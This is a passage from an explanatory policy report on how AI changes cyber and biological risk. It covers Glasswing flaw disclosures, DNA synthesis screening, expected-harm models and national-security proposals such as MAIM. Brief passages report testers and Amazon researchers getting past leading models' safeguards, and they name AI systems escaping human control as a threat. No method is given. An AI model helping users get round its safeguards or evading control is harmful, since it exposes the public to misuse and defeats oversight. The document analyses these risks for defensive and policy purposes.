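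Withers adds that unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers. A hospital can't let an AI agent install a fix that might bring down its patient records, whereas a criminal loses little if an attack crashes. He doesn't think the outcome is settled, and says older forms of AI have mostly helped defenders. Searching code for flaws also doesn't stop an intruder who has a stolen password.

### Project Glasswing

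In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, puts the partners' total at more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself:

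| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Serious flaws among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

At their request, maintainers received up to 175 of the 530 directly, without a human check. If the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones, the model has already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in the projects (6,202 × 62.4%).

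Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Only about one in seven reported flaws had been patched, so if the average covers only those, the real delay is longer. Anthropic expected many more patches, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But it admitted that its reports were adding to the load on an overloaded system. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

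The queue was still long at the end of the summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

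Even at 421 fixes in five months, or about 84 a month, fixing 3,900 serious flaws would take nearly four years, and longer if some of the effort went into minor ones.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of the findings it has checked are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, because withdrawing a report takes much less time than repairing a program, so withdrawals will outnumber fixes at first. His severity figures are more informative. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers thus counted about 56% as many serious flaws as Claude did, not far below the 62% in Anthropic's own checks.

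The security writer Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complains that almost none of the flaws have patches and that Anthropic won't release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In tests that spring, AISI and XBOW found that Mythos outperformed the models they compared it with, although GPT-5.5 soon matched it on AISI's tests. If Schneier is right, neither attackers nor defenders need special access to find most flaws.

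Companies fix their own code much faster. According to Anthropic, customers of its security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. For now, then, defenders mainly lack people to check findings and to write and test patches. Breunig and Withers both focus on the cost of computing, but spending more on tokens would mostly add to the backlog of findings waiting for those people.

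A patch also has to reach users, and attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws that are already public. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws known to be under attack. The median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a single year, according to figures from the security firm Rapid7 cited by FOSSA, a software-security company. A flaw enters the catalogue only after attackers have used it, so an organisation that installs updates once a month would often be too late. The figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

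### OpenAI's head start for defenders

OpenAI has also tried to give defenders better tools before attackers get them. In April 2026, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced that the company was expanding a vetting programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who would get a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI president Greg Brockman argued in *The Defender's Window* that defenders had little time left. He called the breach a preview of what a typical attacker would be able to do within months. The security company 7AI, which dates the phrase to August 2026, defines the "window" as the period in which defenders can adopt AI before attackers have equivalent abilities.

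OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* warns that AI agents can already run long cyber operations using open-weight models. It describes a "Defense Factory", an automated system that continuously finds, confirms and fixes flaws in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise access to Daybreak, its security programme, for organisations that could not easily pay, such as local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software.

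OpenAI sells the tools it urges people to adopt, but independent evidence supports its view that time is short. AISI put the lag between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months, far less than the nearly four years the Glasswing queue would take to clear at its early pace. Subsidised computing will help organisations that have staff to act on the findings. Volunteer maintainers would benefit more from automated fixing, if the fixes are good enough to accept without days of checking.

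### Why biology is slower to defend

A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but a vaccine has to go through development, trials and manufacture before health workers can give it to people one at a time. AI may speed up the research, but it does much less for the later stages.

Even a small attack is expensive to clean up. After the anthrax letters of 2001, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and delay is far more harmful with an agent that does. If cases double every five days, a response that starts 30 days late faces 2⁶ = 64 times as many cases as one that starts on time.

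Early detection would therefore help a great deal, but it is patchy. American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The company Radical Numerics claims its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, Homeland Security News Wire reports in *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

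### Checking orders for DNA

Responding to a biological attack is slow, so defence relies heavily on stopping attackers beforehand. One way to do this is DNA synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA check what customers order and who they are.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a synthetic DNA company, describes how a seller screens orders. The seller compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, the seller looks into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening costs money and delays some orders, and a company that refuses a customer may lose the sale to a competitor that doesn't screen. Gammack therefore wants the government to make screening compulsory.

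The American government has done so for part of the market. ASPR's official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, describes a screening framework that the White House released in April 2024. The framework made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on buying only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

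NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises the new rules. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must:

- screen all orders above a minimum length, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
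- check who their customers are
- report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST must verify. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an adversary, whereas the old framework let suppliers vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

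In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarises a report in *Science*, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified screening of synthetic DNA real progress. He worries, though, that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without guaranteed funding. The two other experts quoted are more critical. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy but thinks that some of its key terms are vague and that it leaves too many orders unchecked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only in the United States, does too little about machines that laboratories already own, and doesn't cover every route to a dangerous pathogen.

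The largest gap is that the rules don't cover private buyers. NTI notes that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to bear the cost. A terrorist group is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy would hinder one mainly by leading suppliers to screen all their customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), written before the new policy, argued that foreign suppliers might also adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

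Congress could close the domestic gap, and bipartisan bills are before both houses. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for compulsory screening of DNA orders. The letter is good evidence of agreement across the AI industry, though the duty would fall on DNA suppliers, not AI companies.

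Screening software also needs constant updates, because most of it looks for a resemblance to known threats. Hindustan Times reports that in a study published in October 2025, some protein sequences redesigned with AI got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would have been dangerous, and the companies had shipped fixes before the paper came out. This quick response depended on well-meaning researchers finding the problem first.

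In October 2026, a federal standard for DNA screening was due to start judging sequences by their function. Less than two weeks beforehand, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared. Judging function is harder than matching sequences, but it matters most against skilled users of biological design tools. A novice following a language model's advice is more likely to want something already known, which existing software is better at catching.

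### Safeguards on the models themselves

Developers combine several safeguards. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate filters that block requests and replies that look harmful. They also monitor accounts and can ban users. Monitoring helps because questions that look harmless individually may be worrying together. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to be able to restrict or revoke access after release if it detects misuse.

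Testers have nevertheless got past the safeguards on leading models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview.

Stricter filters would stop more attackers, but they would also block more legitimate researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 users asking about a sensitive subject is malicious, and that a filter stops 95% of malicious users but also 1% of the others. Among a million users, it would stop 95 malicious people and 9,999 innocent ones. When malicious users are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops people who mean no harm. Some of them may be studying vaccines or repairing software, so blocking them could also hinder defensive work.

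Vetted access reduces this problem. Anthropic lets approved security professionals work without some of its cyber safeguards, and OpenAI's vetting programme does much the same. But checking people takes time, and it favours those who work for well-known institutions. An independent researcher, or a scientist in a country the company doesn't serve, may find it hard to qualify. An approved person could also misuse the model or lose control of their account.

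A closed model's safeguards don't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model, so they do little to keep an ability from attackers once an open-weight model has it too. Patching software and screening DNA orders still work, whichever model the attacker used.

### When would defenders win?

In computer security, defenders win if they find a flaw, write a patch and install it before an attacker can use the flaw. A company with its own security staff and automatic updates can do this in weeks, well within a lag of several months. Two volunteers maintaining a program may miss the deadline, and so may a factory that can't switch off its machines for an update. Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on a patch arriving in time, such as a second check at login and detailed records of network activity, which also help against stolen passwords. AI could therefore make well-run organisations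 safer than they are today and neglected ones much easier to attack.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio has set 2030 targets for DNA screening. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9).

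How much protection this gives depends on what the buyer knows. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order through, but one who knew which suppliers were careless would have a much better chance. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting refused orders strengthens the deterrent, because the FBI may then visit the buyer.

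Screening can fail even if suppliers meet these targets, and it can't stop someone who obtains a pathogen without ordering DNA. 王 reports that Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. Those would also help against a natural pandemic, but only if governments pay for them before an outbreak starts.

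## How much harm would AI assistance add?

How much to spend on vaccines, DNA screening or faster software repair depends on how much harm AI-assisted attacks would otherwise cause. Test scores alone don't measure that harm, so since 2025 several groups of analysts have tried to estimate expected deaths or dollar losses per year from what language models can do. An expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths counts as 1,000 expected deaths, even though there is a 99% chance that nobody dies.

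The basic formula is

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

To find how much harm AI adds, analysts estimate the harm with and without AI and take the difference. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this for each kind of attack and add up the differences. They then adjust for how the developer releases the language model. Ordinary public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, vetted access counts as less, and an open-weight release can count as more than 1.

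Estimates of the harm AI would add depend heavily on the estimate of harm without it. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. If AI increased losses by 5%, it would add $25 billion to the first figure and $0.8 billion to the second.

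### A worked example from cybercrime

Consider ten attackers who each launch 200 attacks a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and do $0.8 million of damage with each success. The figures come from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the non-profit SaferAI. The expected harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

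The table shows what happens if AI raises one factor at a time by half. The increases are illustrative.

| Change | Annual harm | How AI might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $102 million | |
| 15 attackers | $154 million | People who lacked the skill join in |
| 300 attacks each | $154 million | AI agents do work that used to take up staff time |
| 9.6% success | $154 million | Attackers make fewer mistakes and find more weaknesses |
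| $1.2 million per success | $154 million | Attackers take on larger or better-defended victims |
| All four | $518 million | |

Each change alone adds about $51 million, and the four separate effects sum to $205 million. Making all four changes together adds $416 million, because the factors multiply. A study that measures only one factor, such as the chance of success, could therefore miss most of the effect. Even if every attack succeeded, these ten people could do only $1.6 billion of damage a year with the other factors unchanged, but the number of attacks has no such ceiling if agents can launch them.

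Murray and colleagues made full estimates for nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They linked each factor to scores on two benchmarks, one of capture-the-flag tasks and one of real software flaws, so anyone can update the estimates as models improve. With the best models of 2025, estimated harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still with a future model that could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks.

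None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. AI also didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, which weakens the idea that it will mainly turn novices into hackers. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI helps most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. AISI's cyber ranges have so far left out the step of getting into a network.

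Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models playing the part of experts generated estimates in large numbers. Where the two could be compared, the models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of increases in quantities such as the number of attackers were often smaller. The models' estimates also expressed more certainty. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

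That certainty may mean very little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found the same pattern on a different question. The middle 90% of language models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. Language models may agree because they learned from similar text, so polling more of them is a poor substitute for asking more people.

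### Deaths from a lone attacker

Biological attacks are too rare to provide a baseline like the one for cybercrime. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, found that the existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still thought the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had nevertheless produced numbers for one narrow case. Righetti works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. His case is an attack by one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He divides the world's potential attackers into three groups. Where a cell below has two figures, the second applies if a language model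 can coach people through the work:

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Could also do it in practice without being stopped | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

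He also assumes that a released virus has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that such an epidemic kills 2.5 million people.

Multiplying the first four inputs for graduates gives about 0.0016 attacks a year without AI, or one every 640 years. With an AI coach, the result rises to about 0.034, or one every 29 years, and graduates account for about three-fifths of all expected attacks. Without AI, about three-quarters come from biologists with doctorates.

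Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range. In the middle result, AI assistance raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths per year rise from 2,000 (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). If AI could also help discover new dangerous viruses, the middle estimate would be about 52,000 deaths per year.

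These forecasts are about a language model that nobody has shown to exist. Righetti's scenario requires a randomised trial to find that AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates complete the laboratory work within three months, and a separate trial to find that AI helps them write a satisfactory plan of attack. The 2025 wet-lab trial, which used easier tasks, found no such gain, though a rise of ten percentage points was near the upper limit of what its data allowed.

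The increase also depends on a guess about motive. Righetti assumes that twice as many graduates and other people would try if they knew that AI made success more likely. Without that doubling, the central inputs give an epidemic risk of about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%, so the guess accounts for nearly half of the added risk.

The evidence for that guess is poor. Righetti got about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year from known plots, and 0.1 from the rate of attempts to assassinate American presidents, which he used as a loose comparison. The experts and forecasters he consulted gave answers ranging from 0.01 to 100, and he settled on 0.03.

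He had better evidence on how long people persist. He estimated from past plots, a survey and ordinary behaviour such as dieting that only 8% of those who put in a month's work would continue for a year. An AI coach would therefore have to help people quickly to make much difference.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, reviewed Righetti's estimates and made their own. Some disagreed so much that their 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. Their medians were close to Righetti's but mostly a little lower, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The reviewers had read his reasoning and figures before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

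The uncertainty grew at each stage of the calculation. The reviewers' range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of potential attackers, about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand for expected deaths.

### Asking more experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a larger survey from 2025, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters gave their estimates without being shown Righetti's. The institute asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

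Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030. But when the institute checked with SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the most capable models were closed and well protected against misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. But many capable models are already open-weight, so only some of these safeguards are still available.

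The survey's 1.5% risk estimate may not apply today, even though language models have passed the virology test. The experts had expected models to take at least five more years to pass it, and they may have pictured a world in which AI had also improved in many other ways. A high score that arrived early, without those other improvements, might have worried them less.

A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, supports this reading. It covered 77 experts and superforecasters after o3 had passed the virology threshold, and their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. They evidently did not think the test result had multiplied the risk by five. The comparison with the earlier survey is rough, because the participants were different and the later survey defined a large outbreak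 as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

### How good are the guesses?

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the outcome of the wet-lab trial before they knew its results. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with language models to complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but 5.2% did. Although the virologists knew the most about the work, their predictions were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

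Experts thus greatly underestimated how soon language models would pass a written virology test and greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory. Neither mistake shows whether their estimates of the probability of an epidemic are too high or too low. But those two predictions were about well-defined questions that researchers could answer within months. Nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% a year in the same way, because even if it were exactly right, there would be about a 97% chance of no epidemic in ten years.

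When 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median forecast was 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They expect a fivefold gain in laboratory success to raise the risk much less than fivefold, presumably because making a virus is only one of the obstacles, and because the risk also includes accidents and attacks by skilled people.

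Estimates differ even more for the rarest outcomes. In a forecasting tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median biological-risk expert put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.8%. For human extinction from the same cause, they gave 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold difference.

Much of the estimated harm comes from the small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people, and such epidemics are almost absent from the historical record. Most of the sources Righetti used imply that an epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people on average. Without the epidemics that kill more than 100 million, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

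His headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations, meaning that half of them gave a higher number, but someone deciding how much to spend usually needs the mean. If the results follow a lognormal curve (one that is bell-shaped when plotted on a logarithmic scale), which fits his range fairly well, the mean is about 8,000. Two analysts who agreed on every input could therefore publish headline figures that differ by a factor of four, because one reported the median and the other the mean.

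### Attackers and defenders respond

The simplest version of the formula lets an analyst change one factor while holding the others fixed, but real attackers are likely to respond to a change in their chances of success. Righetti found that raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and that raising the number who attempt an attack to one per million left them below 33,000. Doing both raised expected deaths above 100,000. The link between skill and motive may therefore matter more than either alone, but there is hardly any evidence about it.

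Attempts may also come in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. One widely reported biological attack could inspire others, but could also lead governments to tighten their defences. Assuming a constant annual rate leaves out both effects.

Better protection can also send attackers elsewhere. If a company blocks an intrusion and the criminals break into a competitor instead, the company avoids a loss, but total losses to society may not fall. Counting every blocked attack as harm prevented therefore overestimates the benefit of defence.

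Estimates can also be too high because they leave out what defenders gain from AI. In the cyber example, suppose AI raises attackers' chance of success by half, but defenders using similar tools cut that higher chance by a third. The two effects cancel, and expected harm stays at $102 million. An analyst who ignored the defenders' gain would report $51 million of added harm. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a language model's dangerous abilities, and Righetti deliberately leaves out new safeguards so that decision-makers can see what safeguards might be worth. Both choices are reasonable for that purpose, but they make the results a poor forecast of what will happen once companies and governments respond.

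Righetti's figures could still be too low for biological risk as a whole because they leave out states, larger terrorist groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person. AI might change the chances of an attack by states and larger groups less, though, because some of them already have the necessary skills.

### When is a small risk worth a large bill?

A danger can be unlikely in any given year and still justify a lot of spending. On the later forecasters' estimate, the chance of an outbreak in 2028 is 0.2%. Halving that chance would prevent at least

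0.1% × 100,000 = 100 expected deaths a year,

if the outbreak is one that kills 100,000 people or more. American agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the figure Righetti uses comes to $8.75 million for each death avoided. At that value, halving the risk would be worth at least $875 million a year. The measures would probably "fail" to prevent anything visible in any given decade, just as most fire insurance never pays out.

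In the 2025 survey's scenario, where half of non-experts could make a virus, safeguards cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points. That would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth about $7.4 billion. The benefit would be larger if outbreaks usually killed far more people than the minimum, as Righetti assumes, or if it included avoided illness and economic damage.

These sums set a rough limit on what is worth spending, but they don't show which measures to fund. Keeping a language model closed, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment might each reduce the risk, but the survey combined several measures in one question. To choose between them, a government would need to know how much each achieves, what it costs and how much medical research strict filters might delay. A vaccine programme that also helps against natural pandemics could be better value even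 if it did less to stop terrorists.

The estimates can also be too uncertain to show whether a programme is worth its cost. Righetti puts the added harm in his main scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A programme that halved this harm for $20 billion a year would prevent about $50 billion of it a year at the central estimate, but only $5 billion at the bottom of the range. He concludes that the danger "demands action, but not overreaction", and favours targeted safeguards.

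A 1% chance of a million deaths also has the same expected harm as 10,000 certain deaths. Some people would do more to prevent the single disaster, because it could overwhelm hospitals and governments while scattered deaths would not. Others would give priority to people who are certain to die without help now. Better estimates of the risk would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

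## Should AI development be treated as a national security matter?

Even a small chance of an AI-assisted epidemic can justify heavy spending on prevention, but that doesn't settle who should be in charge. Governments usually leave dangerous products, such as cars and medicines, to ordinary regulators. They treat a few, such as nuclear weapons, as national security matters, which brings in intelligence agencies, secrecy and emergency powers.

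People who want AI development treated as a national security matter may have any of three policies in mind. Under the narrowest, officials would test models for skill in hacking or virology, restrict those that cross a threshold and leave the rest of AI alone. A wider policy would treat the leading developers like arms manufacturers, with vetted staff, guarded computers and perhaps government inspectors on site. The widest would put development under state direction, usually on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A good reason to test models may not justify nationalising the companies that make them.

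### Why involve security agencies?

If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, the public bears almost all of the harm and the developer very little. Suppose a filter costs a developer $50 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected harm. If the developer would bear only 5% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the filter saves it $25 million, which is less than the filter costs, so the developer is better off without it. This is a sound reason to regulate AI companies, but it doesn't by itself make AI development a national security matter, because the same reasoning applies to a factory that pollutes a river.

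The case for security agencies rests more on what they know. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that companies need the government's secret intelligence about threats, while the government needs to know who is sending suspicious requests to the companies' models. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, says that no established channel exists for sharing such information about biological risks. Export control laws can also discourage sharing, because a company that passes on a dangerous finding may be breaking them. When scientists used Claude for pathogen research, Anthropic could not tell whether any of them meant to build a weapon, but an intelligence agency might have known more about their institutes.

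Companies may also need government help against foreign spies. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), RAND found that without government assistance, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights (a model's trained parameters). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that American AI research is already vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party.

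A dangerous ability may appear with little warning. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) consider what would happen if users bypassed a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Officials would have no time to work out which agency was responsible, so Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with developers' staff, inspectors inside the companies and emergency drills.

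*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the American government had to improvise in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reportedly got past the safeguards on two Anthropic models. Within 24 hours, an order took both models offline worldwide, and the public did not get access back for 18 days.

### Does the argument need cheap weapons?

Some of these steps hold however far off cheap weapons are, and others don't:

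| Step | If cheap weapons are near | If they are far off |
|---|---|---|
| The public bears the harm | Holds for biology and cyber | Holds for cyberattacks by skilled groups, weaker for biology |
| Governments hold secret knowledge | Holds | Holds for states and skilled users |
| States will try to steal models | Holds | Holds |
| Warning may be short | Holds | Mostly fails |

Theft of AI models is a national security concern even if no novice ever makes a virus, because a rival state can use a stolen model to spy, run cyber operations or save years of research. The concern that governments will have little warning depends much more on cheap weapons being near. If models' biological skills improve slowly, as recent virology scores suggest they might, governments have time to pass ordinary laws. They have less time in computer security, where AISI has repeatedly forecast slower progress than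 occurred.

The closer cheap weapons are, the more urgent government action becomes, but the less a government can achieve by guarding the best models. Open-weight models are only months behind, so guarding a frontier model keeps its abilities from the public for months at most.

### *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for treating AI as a security matter. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect threats from rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control, and they propose one response to states and another to terrorists.

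The response to terrorists is nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology in few hands. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict a technology if it could cause a catastrophe and favors attackers. They think biology meets this test because cures take longer to develop than new pathogens. They think attacks on power grids and water systems also meet it, since these systems may run software that nobody has patched for years. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. Their test therefore supports controlling some AI abilities rather than AI in general.

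The controls would apply to chips, model weights and users. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence recording who receives them, and inspectors would check that the recipients still had the chips. The chips could estimate their location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if somebody took them to a country where they weren't allowed. Developers would protect their weights from theft and their models from misuse.

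Hendrycks and colleagues have less evidence that terrorists are close to using AI in this way. They cite high scores on virology tests, which measure written knowledge. They also cite Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack, but that used a chemical weapon, and the cult's biological weapons all failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system, so they would sabotage the project before it finished. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Because every government would expect this, none would try to get far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation, since data centres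 are hard to defend. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack it can see, while a country following MAIM has to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's research will soon produce. If the guess is wrong, it has attacked a project that didn't pose the danger it feared. Forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong even when the forecasters could test the models themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the risk of mistaken attacks through inspections and a clear understanding of which actions would provoke which responses, but rivals would have to agree to both.

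The rest of the plan, called competitiveness, includes making AI chips domestically in case a conflict over Taiwan cuts off supplies, letting more AI scientists immigrate, and using AI in the armed forces. Only the nonproliferation measures depend on the claim that language models could make weapons cheap, since competitiveness and deterrence would make just as much sense if terrorists never used the models.

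### A state project

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the government directing AI development in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival depends on getting it before China does. He writes that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

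Leopold Aschenbrenner's case rests on winning that race and keeping the results secret. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, June 2024) quoted his warning that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. That period ended in June 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because neither the spies nor the company they stole from is likely to disclose a theft.

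Readers disagree about how much state control Aschenbrenner wants. Buteau thinks he doesn't necessarily mean literal nationalisation (*Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place*), while Dubach thinks he is calling for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history (*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). Aschenbrenner also has money at stake, since he went on to run a $1.5 billion hedge fund (Fortune, 2025). The Fortune article about the fund compares the purpose of his essay with that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which alerted American leaders to the Soviet threat.

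A single project would at least give spies fewer targets. Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance of losing a model to thieves in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A single state project with the same 10% risk would be about four times safer. But it would attract far more spies, and it would be no safer if its own risk reached 41%.

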